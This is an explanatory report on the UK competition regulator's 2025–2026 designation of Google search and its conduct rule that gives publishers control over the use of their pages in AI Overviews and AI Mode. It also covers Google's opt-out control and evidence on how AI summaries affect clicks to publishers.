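# The UK's conduct requirements for Google search, including publisher control over AI answers

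## How Google search came under special UK rules, January 2025 to January 2026

Google handles more than nine in ten general web searches in the United Kingdom. Since October 2025 it has had "strategic market status", a legal designation for firms with large and lasting power in a digital activity. This allows the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, to write binding rules specifically for Google, called conduct requirements. The CMA proposed four of them in January 2026 and imposed three that June. One of them deals directly with AI. Google now puts AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, on its results page and offers a conversational form of search called AI Mode. Both draw on pages that other people wrote, and many of those people wanted to keep their work out of the summaries without disappearing from search.

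### How a web page reaches an AI answer

Suppose a local newspaper publishes a page reporting that the council will close a bridge for eight weeks. Google's crawler, a program called Googlebot that finds pages by following links, downloads a copy. Google then indexes the copy, storing its contents in a searchable database. The index holds hundreds of billions of pages, according to the final decision by the regulator, the CMA, *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* (2025). When somebody searches for news of the bridge, Google interprets the query, scores candidate pages for relevance and quality, and lists the newspaper's page as a link with a short extract, or snippet. If the searcher clicks, the newspaper can show them advertising or sell them a subscription.

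Generative AI adds further uses for the same text. In grounding, Google retrieves pages when someone asks a question and passes their contents to a language model, which writes an answer from them. An AI Overview could give the dates of the bridge closure at the top of the results page and link to the newspaper, but the searcher would have less reason to follow the link. Training happens earlier and sets a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, using an enormous body of text of which the bridge report would be a tiny part. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a task, such as summarising search results.

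If a publisher no longer wants Google to use a page such as the bridge report, Google can stop grounding answers in it from one day to the next, but a model already trained on the page remains affected until Google retrains or replaces the model.

Google's Gemini assistant, a chatbot separate from the search engine, can also use the page. Google told the CMA that for a minority of prompts, the assistant sends a query to Google Search and combines the ranked results with other inputs to generate its reply.

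### What a site could refuse before 2026

A site owner had several controls, and none would take a page out of AI Overviews while leaving its ordinary listing intact.

The bluntest option was to block Googlebot in robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers what they may fetch from a site. That kept the newspaper's text out of AI Overviews, but also out of ordinary search. At best, Google might still list a page's address without a description if other sites linked to it.

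A newspaper could also use a "nosnippet" tag, or cap the length of the extract, to restrict what Google could feed into an AI Overview. The tag also applied to the ordinary search result, so the newspaper kept its link but lost the text that gives people a reason to click on it.

Google-Extended, a separate entry in robots.txt, covered AI outside search. A site could use it to stop Google from using its pages to train Gemini models or ground answers in the Gemini assistant. This did not affect the site's search listing. It also did not keep the site's pages out of AI Overviews, because Google treats those as a feature of search. The control's exact scope was unclear enough that the CMA later proposed requiring Google to explain it.

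All this follows from Google's decision to crawl pages once and use them for both search and AI summaries. The CMA's *Google's general search services* (2026) concluded that publishers had "no realistic option" but to let Google crawl them, because so much of their audience arrives through it. The CMA uses "publisher" for anyone who makes content available on the web, including shops and hobbyists as well as newspapers. It also saw harm to Google's rivals, because they could not match Google's access to content for AI answers.

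### The Act

The CMA's power to intervene comes from the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* (the Act), whose digital markets regime came into force in January 2025. Under the Act, the CMA describes a "digital activity", such as running a search engine, and assesses one firm's power in it, whereas traditional competition cases usually begin by defining the boundaries of a market.

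The CMA can designate a firm only if the firm's group has a turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK, and the activity is linked to the UK. It must also establish that the firm has both "substantial and entrenched market power" and "a position of strategic significance". When assessing market power, it must look at least five years ahead and allow for foreseeable developments. A firm has strategic significance if it has great size or scale in the activity, if a significant number of other businesses use its service, if it can extend its market power into other activities, or if it can substantially influence how other firms behave. Under the Act, the CMA must consult the public on its proposed decision and reach a final one within nine months of its opening notice. If it misses the deadline, the firm counts as undesignated.

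A designation lasts five years and brings no rules with it automatically. Each conduct requirement under the Act, a rule on how the firm must behave in the designated activity, needs its own justification. It must serve at least one of three purposes:

- fair dealing, meaning that users get fair treatment and can deal with the firm on reasonable terms;
- open choices, meaning that users can choose freely and easily between the firm's services and other companies';
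- trust and transparency, meaning that users have the information they need to understand the service and decide whether and how to use it.

"User" here covers any person or business that interacts with the activity at any level of the supply chain, so it includes a newspaper that appears in the search results as well as the person searching. Without this broad definition, it would be hard to see how a rule for publishers could fit under a competition statute's provisions on fair dealing with users.

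The requirement must also belong to a closed list of permitted types, such as obliging the firm to trade on fair and reasonable terms or stopping it from using data unfairly. It must also be proportionate, which the CMA explains as being effective in achieving its aim, imposing no more than the aim needs, being the least onerous of any equally effective options, and avoiding disadvantages out of proportion to the aim. The CMA usually weighs the size of costs and benefits "in the round" rather than putting a figure on them. Anyone pressing for a tougher remedy therefore has to show that it would work better than the milder one, not just that it would work.

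Before imposing or revoking a requirement, the CMA must consult publicly and consider in particular the likely benefits for consumers. After imposing a requirement, it must keep it under review and can vary or revoke it. The maximum fine under the Act is 10% of the group's worldwide turnover, 5% of its daily worldwide turnover for each day of a continuing breach, or a combination of the two. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenues of about £274 billion in 2024, so the maximum fixed fine would be around £27 billion.

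### The investigation and its evidence

The CMA opened its investigation of Google search, the first under the new regime, on 14 January 2025. It requested information from 80 market participants and held roundtables with publishers, advertisers and specialised search services. On 24 June it published a proposed decision to designate Google and invited comments until 22 July. It issued its final decision on 10 October, three days before the statutory deadline.

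Market share was central to the case. The CMA found that Google had accounted for over 90% of UK use of traditional general search engines for at least 15 years. Microsoft's Bing, the next largest, had less than 5%. More than 200,000 UK firms spent over £10 billion on Google search advertising in 2024. In June, the CMA (2025) had calculated this spending at more than £33,000 per advertiser, and said it would expect the cost to be lower under effective competition. It also estimated that Google's UK search business earned at least £3–4 billion in 2024 beyond a normal return on capital.

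A high share can be temporary, so the CMA also had to explain why Google's would last. It pointed to Google's control of the Android operating system and the Chrome browser, its payments to Apple to be the default search engine on Apple devices, its data on past searches, and the expense of building a rival index. These advantages reinforce one another, because users attract advertisers, whose money pays for the default positions that bring in more users.

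Google's best counter-argument was that it faced competition from AI assistants, especially ChatGPT. It told the CMA that the proposed decision had given an incomplete account of this competition, and cited the assistants' rapid growth and the vast sums invested in them. By June 2025, ChatGPT was receiving between 10% and 15% as many UK queries as Google Search, up from below 5% six months earlier. (The CMA published many of its figures only as ranges, to protect confidential data.) Google's share of queries depends heavily on which AI prompts are counted. Counting every prompt to an AI assistant puts it between 70% and 80%, but many of those prompts are requests for computer code or a draft letter. When the CMA counted only AI queries grounded in web search, the ones most likely to replace a Google search, Google's share was above 90%.

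That narrower count seems fairer for a decision about search, although the proportion of ChatGPT queries grounded in search was also rising, from 1–2% in September 2024 to 5–10% in June 2025. The CMA accepted that AI assistants were an emerging threat and that the extent of that threat was uncertain. It also thought AI might strengthen Google, which can offer generative features to its existing users. AI Overviews already appeared for more UK queries than ChatGPT received in total. The CMA therefore judged that Google's power was likely to last the five years. When it announced the designation, the CMA stressed that it was not a finding of wrongdoing.

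### Which AI products the designation covers

The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google agreed that it should, and described them to the CMA as "deeply embedded within the Search infrastructure". The designation also covers the news features that bring publishers most of their Google traffic: the Top Stories panel, the News tab and Discover (a feed of suggested articles). It does not cover the smaller standalone Google News product.

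The CMA left out the Gemini assistant, whose inclusion was disputed. It reasoned that the assistant operates as a customer of Google Search, using it for a minority of prompts and mixing the results with other material. Evidence on how people used Gemini was mixed, and prompts to it numbered less than 1% of Google Search queries. The Knight Georgetown Institute's *KGI Comments on SMS Investigation into Google's General Search Services* (2025), a submission from a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, objected that Google could easily change several of the factors behind this reasoning if it suited the company. Google wanted the question reopened only if circumstances changed on the key factors, for example if Gemini came to share search's branding, access and revenue model and led the market for AI assistants. The CMA refused to accept that limit but promised a public consultation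 before any change.

Although Gemini was excluded from the designation, conduct requirements could still cover it. The Act permits requirements that stop a firm from extending its power in the designated activity to other products. Google argued that using the Act this way would undermine the point of designating a specific activity, but the CMA rejected the argument. This matters to publishers because text that Google gathers for search can end up in Gemini's answers.

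### The June 2025 roadmap

Although the law did not require it, the CMA set out the order in which it planned to act alongside the proposed decision. Its *Roadmap of possible measures to improve competition in search* (2025) put choice screens, fair ranking, publisher controls and data portability in the first group, "Category 1". The CMA thought the case for these was strong and that it could move quickly, in several instances because Google already did something similar voluntarily or in other countries. It planned to consult on them in autumn 2025.

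The CMA left payment for publishers to the next group, for the first half of 2026 onwards, along with the treatment of specialised search services such as flight comparison sites and the transparency of search advertising. It considered these issues more complex, and on payment it also wanted to take account of the government's separate work on copyright and AI. It hoped that control over content would itself help publishers secure fairer terms. That is plausible, since being able to refuse strengthens a supplier's bargaining position, but it depends on Google wanting the content enough to pay for it.

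For at least the first half of the designation, the CMA set aside limits on the number of ads, regulation of ad prices and broad restrictions on Google's use of personal data, citing thin evidence or a high risk of unintended effects. It did not rank restrictions on default deals with companies such as Apple or obligations to share search data with competitors, because a US court was then considering similar remedies in the Department of Justice's case against Google and the CMA preferred to see the result first.

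*UK Announces Proposed Measures in Google Investigation*, an early outside assessment from Tech Policy Press, called the package "slightly underwhelming" and mostly a copy of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law for large platforms. The exception was publisher control, which it described as potentially "hugely consequential".

### The proposals of January 2026

The autumn consultation slipped to 28 January 2026. The four proposals, as the CMA announced them, were these:

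- Google would have to give publishers more choice over the use of their content in AI answers, along with better information and proper attribution.
- It would have to rank search results fairly, including in AI Overviews and AI Mode, and run an effective complaints process.
- It would have to show choice screens on Android phones and in Chrome, so that people could pick their default search service more easily.
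- It would have to keep offering its existing tool for transferring search data, which until then it had provided voluntarily.

The CMA postponed its decision on payment for publishers. In a blog post published the same day, *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026), it said it would wait 12 months to see the effect of the first measures before deciding whether to act on fair and reasonable terms. The US court had issued its final remedies judgment by then, and the CMA was still assessing what it meant for the UK.

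The consultation closed on 25 February. That month the CMA held online roundtables for businesses, trade associations and civil society groups on each proposal. It published the consultation responses on 18 March, according to its case page, *Google's general search and search advertising services*.

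## The publisher rule from draft to final text, January to June 2026

The CMA based its publisher rule on three concerns: publishers had too little choice over Google's use of their pages in AI answers, too little information about that use, and too little assurance that the answers would credit them. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), on which it consulted from 28 January, showed that 13 news and press publishers depended on Google Search and Discover for 37% of their online referrals, more than they got from all other outside sources together. Using the "nosnippet" tag to stay out of AI Overviews also reduced publishers' traffic. In research that Google published in 2019, showing less detail about a page cut traffic to publishers by 45%.

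The draft required Google to let publishers withhold their pages from grounding in AI Overviews and AI Mode, and from training and grounding in products outside search, such as the Gemini assistant. It also required Google to explain how it used their content, give them figures on how people engaged with it, and take reasonable steps to attribute it "sufficiently".

On 3 June, the CMA imposed the rule, its first under the new regime. The final decision, which has the same title as the consultation document (CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026)), kept this structure but changed much of the detail.

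### The estimate of costs and benefits

A conduct requirement has to be proportionate, so in January the CMA assessed whether this one would be worth its cost. It gave £40 million a year as a reasonable upper bound on the direct cost to Google, mostly for building the new control.

On the benefit side, the CMA counted gains to publishers and readers. UK web publishers have digital revenues of between £3.5 billion and £9 billion a year. If the rule protected 0.2% of that, publishers would gain £6–17 million a year. For readers, the CMA took an academic estimate of what online content is worth to people beyond what they pay, removed the largest platforms' share, and applied the same 0.2%. This gave £26–94 million, bringing the total benefit to £32–111 million.

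The 0.2% is an assumption. The CMA calculated that achieving it would require protecting about 0.7% of the traffic that publishers get from Google, but it had no trial of the control to show that this would happen. It also averaged the benefits over four years and the costs over five. Over five years, the benefits come to roughly £26–89 million. To cover its costs, the rule would have to protect about 0.3% of revenue and content at the low end of that range, and less than 0.1% at the high end.

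Google objected that the CMA had overstated how much news traffic comes from search. In June the CMA replied that the benefits it had not counted, such as the value of news to society, were larger than any such error. It gathered no further evidence. The calculation shows that a very small effect would justify the rule, but it does not predict how large the effect will be.

### Fine-tuning, single pages and separate AI features

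The draft did not cover fine-tuning of the models behind AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google had told the CMA that fine-tuning posed "no realistic prospect of harm" to publishers because it teaches a model how to process information, not what to display. Google also warned that fine-tuned models help rank ordinary search results, so an opt-out could lead it to misrank a publisher's pages. It said it would probably have to maintain duplicate models to keep ranking separate from answer writing.

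Publishers disputed the claim that fine-tuning was harmless (Tobitt, 2026, *UK publishers urge CMA to curb Google*). Guardian Media Group argued that fine-tuning makes a model's knowledge more current, which could reduce what AI firms will pay to retrieve fresh news. It also pointed out that Google's warning implied a continuing link between AI use and search ranking, which could make the promised choice meaningless. Others feared that Google would fine-tune on pages it could no longer use for grounding.

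At the February roundtables, the CMA still thought it unnecessary to cover fine-tuning, according to its *Proposed Publisher CR roundtable summary* ("CR" stands for conduct requirement). It reversed its position after Google confirmed that it could keep withheld content out of fine-tuning for models used exclusively to write AI answers, and that it did not expect to need an extra control to do so. The CMA's *Publisher CR Notice*, which contains the binding text, requires the controls to "cover the training and grounding" of Google's AI both inside and outside search, and the CMA counts fine-tuning as training. Google does not have to remove content that its models have already absorbed, according to the CMA's *Publisher CR Interpretative Notes*.

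The reversal seems right, since Google's warning about ranking is much weaker if Google can treat the models separately. Some doubt remains about a model that both ranks pages and writes answers, because Google's assurance covered only models that just write answers.

The notes also tie the fine-tuning opt-out to Google-Extended, the existing control for AI outside search. A publisher that opts its pages out of training therefore also stops the Gemini assistant from drawing on them for its answers. Many publishers had asked for separate controls. Google called this free-riding, because a site could get traffic from AI answers while refusing to contribute to the models that write them. The CMA rejected the request for a different reason. It had seen no evidence that splitting Google-Extended was needed to address Google's advantage from search.

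Publishers did better on page-level control. In the January draft, this appeared only in the interpretative notes, which Google may depart from if it can show that it complies another way. In June the CMA moved it into the rule itself, added control at directory level (a whole section of a site), and required both to work "effectively and efficiently". A local newspaper could, for example, leave its report of a bridge closure in AI Overviews but withhold an investigation that took six months.

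Google had objected that page-level control would require constant re-crawling and give users an inconsistent experience. The CMA saw no evidence of extra crawling and noted that Google already offers comparable controls, such as nosnippet. Google then accepted that it could build the control if given nine months, rather than the six allowed for the rest of the rule, and the CMA agreed. The CMA may revisit this provision if an industry standard emerges. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, is working on one.

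The CMA refused to require separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode. DMG Media, which publishes the *Daily Mail*, and the Professional Publishers Association had argued that AI Overviews are so prominent that a publisher may feel obliged to appear in them, and a single control would then force it into AI Mode as well. Google replied that the two were merging into one experience. The CMA accepted that separate controls could be effective but thought they might be more burdensome and too complicated. It also said it had seen no evidence that they were necessary.

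The argument about complexity is not very convincing, given that the CMA was requiring control over every page. Evidence is lacking partly because Google does not give publishers separate figures for the two features. But if the features do merge, a rule written around today's product names would soon be out of date.

### One crawler or several

Many publishers instead wanted crawler separation, which would require Google to use different crawlers to collect pages for search and for generative AI, so that a site could admit one and block the other. The BBC, Guardian Media Group, DMG Media, the News Media Alliance (a trade association) and Cloudflare (which delivers web pages for many sites) told the CMA that its proposed controls were not an effective substitute. Separate crawlers would let a site see from its own records what Google was collecting and why, and the site would not have to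 rely on Google to honour a request. Some also expected separation to help outside firms build tools and marketplaces for licensing content.

Google called this an extreme structural remedy with no tangible benefit to consumers. It put its own direct costs at more than £150 million a year, and those of website owners, hosts and delivery networks at hundreds of millions, though it said these estimates were only directional. Microsoft also thought the remedy disproportionate. The Association of Online Publishers replied that Microsoft and OpenAI already run separate crawlers, so the remedy must be feasible.

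The CMA concluded that the two remedies were comparably effective and that separation would cost more. Under the Act's proportionality test, those findings were enough to reject separation, so the finding on effectiveness most needs scrutiny.

The case for regulating how Google uses pages internally, rather than requiring separate crawlers, holds up fairly well. A newspaper that wants to appear in search must let Google's search crawler in, which gives Google a copy of the page even if the newspaper blocks the AI crawler. Only a rule about Google's internal conduct can stop it from passing that copy to its AI systems. Separate crawlers would give publishers better records, but somebody would still have to check how Google uses the pages internally.

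The evidence on cost is rougher. In January the CMA assumed that separation would increase crawling by 30%, because OpenAI's crawlers operated at about 30% of Googlebot's scale, so website owners and others would pay at least £25–50 million a year for the extra data transfer. It estimated the cost of Google's extra electricity at £30–45 million by scaling up figures from Common Crawl, a much smaller crawling operation. Cloudflare argued that sites could reduce the load on their servers by blocking the crawler they did not want. None of these estimates deserves much confidence, but crawling many pages twice is unlikely to be cheaper than crawling them once and recording the owner's preference.

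The CMA's decision on monitoring Google's compliance is harder to defend. In January it proposed an independent audit at the outset, including deliberate attempts to make withheld content appear in AI answers, because publishers did not trust Google to apply its controls as described. Google called the audit inefficient and disproportionate, and the CMA dropped it in June. It will rely instead on Google's implementation plan, compliance reports every six months for the first year and normally every year after that, and its power to commission an independent report if it has concerns. The CMA rejected separate crawlers partly because monitoring would be essential with or without them, yet it dropped the most independent part of that monitoring.

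### Consent, copyright and payment

The rule lets Google use a page unless the publisher objects. DMG Media, the Music Publishers Association and the campaign group Movement for an Open Web wanted it to require Google to obtain consent first. Corint Media, a German company that manages press publishers' rights, argued that publishers had agreed to let Google crawl their pages only to display and link to them.

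Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen, who responded jointly, thought an opt-out would fail and proposed mandatory licensing. They pointed to the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which gave publishers the right to refuse or charge for use of their content. In their view, Google's stronger bargaining position had undermined that right.

Others objected that the rule was too strict. The International Center for Law and Economics, a US research centre, warned of two tiers of obligation, in which Google would need effective consent for grounding while other AI developers would only have to follow copyright law. Google said the rule could place it under "heavier restrictions than its close AI rivals".

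The CMA replied to both sides that its rule deals with Google's power in search and is independent of copyright policy, which the government is still working on. This is a sound reply to Google, because the rule gives publishers a freedom with Google that they already have with its rivals. A site can block OpenAI's crawlers without losing its place in Google's results, and Cloudflare data suggested that publishers opt out of rival AI assistants materially more often than they use Google-Extended.

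It is a weaker answer to those who wanted prior consent, because it does not address what happens by default. Under an opt-out, Google can keep using the pages of publishers who do nothing, including owners of small sites who never hear of the control.

Payment was the other large demand. Several respondents doubted that publishers could in practice leave AI Overviews, given their prominence, and DMG Media and the consumer group Which? (2026) asked the CMA to speed up its work on fair terms. The CMA said in June that the rule would put publishers "in a stronger position to negotiate content deals with Google". Their negotiating position matters even more if KGI (2026), the Georgetown policy centre, is right that the whole package will make at most a marginal difference to market shares in search.

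The CMA's reasoning suggests that any gain in bargaining power will be uneven. When it considered whether opt-outs would make AI answers worse, it was reassured by the size of Google's index, which probably contains a substitute for whatever a publisher withholds. It did expect Google to make deals with "key publishers" to keep their content. Such a deal is plausible for a large newspaper with exclusive reporting, but much less so for a website with household advice that several other sites also publish.

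By June the CMA was less definite about waiting 12 months before deciding on payment. It acknowledged publishers' concerns, especially given the changes to search that Google had announced on 19 May, including more AI features and agents. It said it would "bring forward work on further measures to ensure a fair exchange of value" if needed. It will watch for deals between Google and publishers as one sign of whether the rule is working, but it set no threshold or date for intervening.

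### Information and attribution

Publishers need to know what they get from AI answers to decide sensibly whether to stay in them, so the rule requires Google to report how often a publisher's content appears in its AI search features (impressions), how often people click through, and the ratio between the two. Google must report these figures separately from those for ordinary search results, which it previously combined with them.

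Google must also label the visits that come from AI features. It had claimed publicly that AI Overviews send "higher quality" clicks, meaning visitors more likely to subscribe or buy, and publishers had no accurate way to test this. With the label, a newspaper can use its own records to see whether those visitors subscribe more often. The CMA preferred this to a quality score calculated by Google, because publishers would trust their own figures more and Google would have less to build.

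The CMA refused to require separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode, although more than a dozen respondents asked for them. Trainline and Skyscanner, among others, said that people use the two features differently or that the features send different amounts of traffic. Google argued that separate figures would be volatile and misleading because users move between the two. The CMA had asked for evidence on this in January, but in June it said little more than that combined figures would be enough. They probably are enough for a publisher deciding whether to use a control that covers both features, but they are less useful for working out which kinds of article do well in each.

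The CMA replaced the vague word "sufficiently" in the attribution rule. Google must now take reasonable steps to attribute content "clearly" and "accurately" and to give users a clear way to reach it. Many publishers had wanted the rule to require prominent attribution or set a minimum standard, but it does neither. The CMA also deleted a note that would have applied to any source making a "significant contribution" to an answer, after Google said it might have to list dozens of irrelevant or unreliable sources. Google must also take account of user experience, design aesthetics and source diversity, which appeared only in the notes in January. The final wording is clearer than the draft, but it leaves Google a lot of room to decide how visible a credit should be.

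The CMA also dropped its plan to make Google publish measurements of how factually accurate its AI answers are. Rival services would not have to publish any, so nobody could compare Google's figures with theirs, and the CMA had no evidence that Google's answers were worse. Google must still explain how it measures and improves accuracy.

Some publishers wanted a formal complaints process for answers that misattribute their work. The CMA thought this too onerous because complaints could come from a significant share of the billions of sites in Google's index. It pointed instead to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under AI answers, and to the publisher's ability to withdraw the affected page. Withdrawing a page is a poor substitute for having the answer corrected, since the publisher loses its place in the answer because of Google's mistake. Google must at least explain how publishers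 can report inaccurate or missing credits, according to the CMA's one-page summary, *The publisher conduct requirement*.

### Penalties, workarounds and borders

An opt-out would be useless if Google punished the sites that used it. The rule forbids Google from pushing those sites down the ordinary results or displaying them differently there, for example by removing their snippets. The CMA conceded in January that Google might not be able to prevent every indirect effect on ranking. Google gave the example of a site that opts out, so attracts fewer clicks, and then loses further traffic. A publisher would find it difficult to tell that further loss from a penalty.

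Google must not get round an opt-out by acquiring the same content elsewhere, for instance by paying another company to crawl the site. But it may use open-source datasets, which anyone can download. Many publishers objected that the legality of some of these datasets is disputed. Rethans, an individual respondent, added that even lawful ones often lack the source information needed for attribution. The CMA replied that the datasets are open to everybody. That makes sense for a rule about Google's special advantages, since a dataset its rivals can also use gives it none. A publisher that wants its work kept out of Google's models altogether will also have to keep it out of these datasets.

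The rule protects publishers anywhere in the world, but only for AI answers shown to users in the UK. Google had worried that the draft might reach answers shown abroad. The CMA based the limit on the user's location because Google already tracks it. It included foreign publishers so that British ones would not lose traffic to competitors unable to opt out. It also added a provision against retaliation, in case Google responded to a UK opt-out by demoting the site in other countries.

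The limit matters for publishers with a large foreign readership. The *Guardian* earns 38% of its revenue overseas, and the *Independent* earns about a quarter in the United States. Under the UK rule, Google can still use a withheld *Guardian* article to answer a question from a reader in New York, though it is free to apply the grounding control more widely.

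## Google's opt-out control and publishers' use of it, June to December 2026

On 3 June 2026, the day the CMA imposed its publisher rule, Google began testing a control that removes a site from AI Overviews and AI Mode but leaves it in ordinary search. Google announced the test in a blog post, *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, and started with a small group of UK sites. Google began applying those sites' choices on 17 June, and some US accounts had the control by July, according to Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now*. The worldwide release began on 31 August (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Console AI performance reports and Search generative AI control*).

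Google was about three months ahead of the legal deadline. The rule covers only answers shown in the UK, but Google doesn't mention any limit by country in its instructions for the control.

Few publishers seem to have used Google's opt-out control so far. Google has not published figures on how many have, and most of the publishers who spoke to the trade press between June and November were waiting for better data.

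### How the control works

The control is a setting in Search Console, a free service that shows site owners how their pages perform on Google. Google's help page, *Search generative AI control*, lists three options. A site owner can include the site, which is the default, exclude it, or choose "inherit", which makes one part of a site follow the setting of the level above.

PPC Land (2026) reported at launch that the control covered only entire domains, but by late July Google's help page included instructions for using it on directories too. In October, Google added a notice about directories whose setting overrides that of the level above (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Console Search Generative AI Control Page Adds Top-Level Notice*).

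Exclusion applies to AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI Overviews in Discover. Google expects to update this list as search changes. A new setting generally takes a few days to work, or longer if Google's systems still hold stored copies of the content. Google then stops using the site's pages to ground answers in these features and stops linking to them there, and the site gets no traffic from these features. The answers still appear, and Google warns that they may contain material from other sites that resembles the excluded site's content.

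Google says it does not use the setting to rank or select pages elsewhere in search. The setting also does not affect a shop's product listings or advertisements. Google may still use an excluded site's pages to improve search more generally, such as to help its systems interpret the language of queries. To keep pages out of AI training, a publisher still has to use Google-Extended, which Google now says covers the models that write AI answers in search.

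It is less clear whether a site that opts out will also disappear from the Top Stories panel when Google puts that panel inside an AI Overview. John Shehata, founder of NewzDash, which sells tracking data to publishers, thinks it probably will, but Google has not confirmed this. NewzDash looked at results for trending news that contained the panel and found it inside an AI Overview in 17.46% of UK cases and 15.5% of US ones, Search Engine Journal reported. NewzDash did not publish its sample sizes.

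If he is right, the rule might not protect the site. The CMA's ban on Google penalising sites that opt out covers only search "outside of search generative AI features", and a panel inside an AI Overview is arguably part of such a feature. For a news publisher, losing a place in that panel could matter much more than losing a citation in the summary.

### What Google still had to add

The control already meets most of the rule's requirements for grounding. It does not yet work at page level, but Google has until 3 March 2027 to add this. The rest of the rule, including control over directories, took effect on 3 December 2026.

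The lack of click data has been a bigger problem for publishers. Google launched the control together with new reports, which it described in *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026). The reports show how often a site appears in AI answers, by page, country, device and date, but not the clicks and click-through rates that the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* also call for. Google had until 3 December to supply those figures.

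*Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reported that publishers still did not have the click data on 10 November. Google had not confirmed whether publishers outside the UK would get it. It is not yet clear whether Google met the December deadline.

The CMA's *Publisher CR Compliance Reporting Notice* gave Google a month from 3 June to submit a compliance plan and name an officer responsible for monitoring its compliance. Google's first compliance report is due on 3 January 2027 and the second on 3 July 2027. Each report must contain data on the use of each control, such as the number of publishers using it. Google must also explain how it checked that the controls work, and list the concerns outsiders raised and what it did about them.

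The CMA expects to make Google publish a summary or a non-confidential version of each report. It won't decide what the public version must include until it receives the report, so the take-up figures may not come out in January.

### Why publishers held back

Publishers' main complaint in June was that Google included them by default and did not give them the data they needed to decide whether to opt out. Stuart Forrest, formerly of the magazine publisher Bauer Media, said in Digiday's *Google's AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can't safely use* that an opt-in system would have required Google to persuade publishers to take part. Phil Andraos, general manager of Reuters Digital, said his company could decide "very quickly" if it had enough data. An unnamed head of search at a lifestyle publisher suspected that Google was withholding click figures because they were low.

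Will Hayter, who runs the CMA's digital markets work, thought people were making too much of the difference between opting in and opting out. He pointed out that Google could in principle comply with either. But this lets Google choose the default, and because Google benefits from having more content, it is hard to see why it would choose to ask publishers first.

Paul Bannister of Raptive, an advertising company that works with independent sites, was harsher, comparing the control to "a light switch while keeping the power plant running". He asked for guaranteed ways to stop Google from training on publishers' pages and using them in answers. He seems partly mistaken, since the new control covers grounding in search and Google-Extended covers training. Jason Kint, who heads the US trade association Digital Content Next, made the stronger point that the rule does nothing about content Google's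 models have already been trained on.

Chris Dicker, chief executive of Candr Media, worried that Google might eventually tie all of Discover to the opt-out control, which would make opting out unrealistic for many publishers.

Others wanted publishers to try the control anyway. At a Press Gazette conference on 30 June, Eugene Huang said it would be a "travesty" if none of them opted out (Tobitt, 2026, *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*). He argued that the CMA would be watching how the industry reacted, and that publishers who waited until their search traffic had collapsed would no longer dare to experiment. Huang had an interest in the matter, since he co-founded Prorata, an AI company that promises to share revenue with publishers and that sponsored the discussion. But Owen Meredith, who runs public policy at the *Daily Mail*, also thought publishers should look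 to use their new right, and Josh Muncke of *The Economist* welcomed another way to "test and experiment".

By the autumn, there was little sign of this. Muncke said his team had not yet tested the control, Abu-Fadel reported, and Dicker said "Everyone is holding off". He expected the click data to arrive just before Black Friday, a bad time for a commercial site to risk its visibility. Carly Steven, who runs the *Daily Mail*'s ecommerce content, stressed the importance of appearing where readers are. Her view and Meredith's may be compatible, since an opt-out that helps a company's negotiators can still reduce its commercial team's readership.

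Forrest feared that Google would present low take-up as proof that publishers were content. A publisher may stay in because AI answers help it or because it cannot tell whether they do, and the number of opt-outs would not show which. The CMA should be able to recognise this. Its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, told a House of Lords committee in July that it would monitor whether the rule gave publishers "meaningful control" and helped them negotiate, as well as what they were paid.

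### What the summaries do to clicks

Independent research gives some idea of what Google's click data might show. The best evidence comes from an experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer, and had them install an extension that recorded their browsing for two weeks. The extension left the search results unchanged for 396 randomly chosen people. For another 374, it removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Over 95% of people in these two groups noticed no change or were unsure.

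About 42% of searches triggered an AI Overview. In those searches, people made an average of 0.38 clicks to outside websites if they saw the summary and 0.61 if the extension had removed it, so the summary reduced clicks by 38%. These averages exclude clicks on ads, which barely changed. People made no outside click in 72% of searches with the summary and 54% without it. Both groups searched about equally often, so extra searches did not make up for the lost clicks. Across all searches, including the majority with no summary, the loss was roughly 15% of clicks.

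Almost all of the effect came from summaries at the top of the page. Removing them did not make people less satisfied with their searches. The remaining 295 participants had all their searches sent to AI Mode, and those who kept using it clicked through to publishers much less often. But so many of the 295 dropped out or bypassed the extension that Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory.

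The paper is a preliminary draft, and people using phones in Britain may behave differently. But random assignment makes it much more informative than the comparisons that publishers usually cite. PPC Land reported that one of these, by the marketing software company Ahrefs, linked AI Overviews to a 58% fall in click-through rates for top-ranking pages, but that figure is a correlation across 300,000 search terms.

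The Pew Research Center's 2025 study is also correlational. It used browsing data from 900 US adults, according to InternetUA's *Британія першою надала видавцям право вийти з ШІ-пошуку Google* (2026). People clicked an ordinary result 8% of the time when an AI Overview appeared and 15% when it did not. They clicked a source cited in the summary 1% of the time. 陳 (2026) reports these click rates in *英國要求Google提供AI Overviews獨立退出權限*, written for the Taiwanese site iThome.

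In Pew's data, Google chose which searches got a summary, and it may have chosen ones that produce few clicks anyway, such as questions with a one-line answer. The experiment suggests that this bias may be small. With summaries removed, searches that would have triggered one averaged 0.61 clicks, against 0.66 for other searches. Pew's proportional drop, about 40% if clicks on cited sources are included, is also similar to the experiment's. But clicks are far less frequent overall in Pew's data, so the absolute numbers are less reliable than the proportions.

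### Leaving alone and leaving together

Pew's percentages can still illustrate the choice a publisher faces. Of 1,000 searches with a summary, about 80 would lead to a click on an ordinary result and 10 to a click on a source cited in the summary. Of 1,000 searches without one, about 150 would lead to a click on an ordinary result. Suppose a newspaper gets a tenth of each kind of click.

| | Ordinary clicks, all sites | Clicks on cited sources, all sites | Newspaper's clicks |
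|---|---|---|---|
| The newspaper stays in | 80 | 10 | 9 |
| The newspaper leaves alone | 80 | 10 | 8 |
| So many sites leave that no summary appears | 150 | 0 | 15 |
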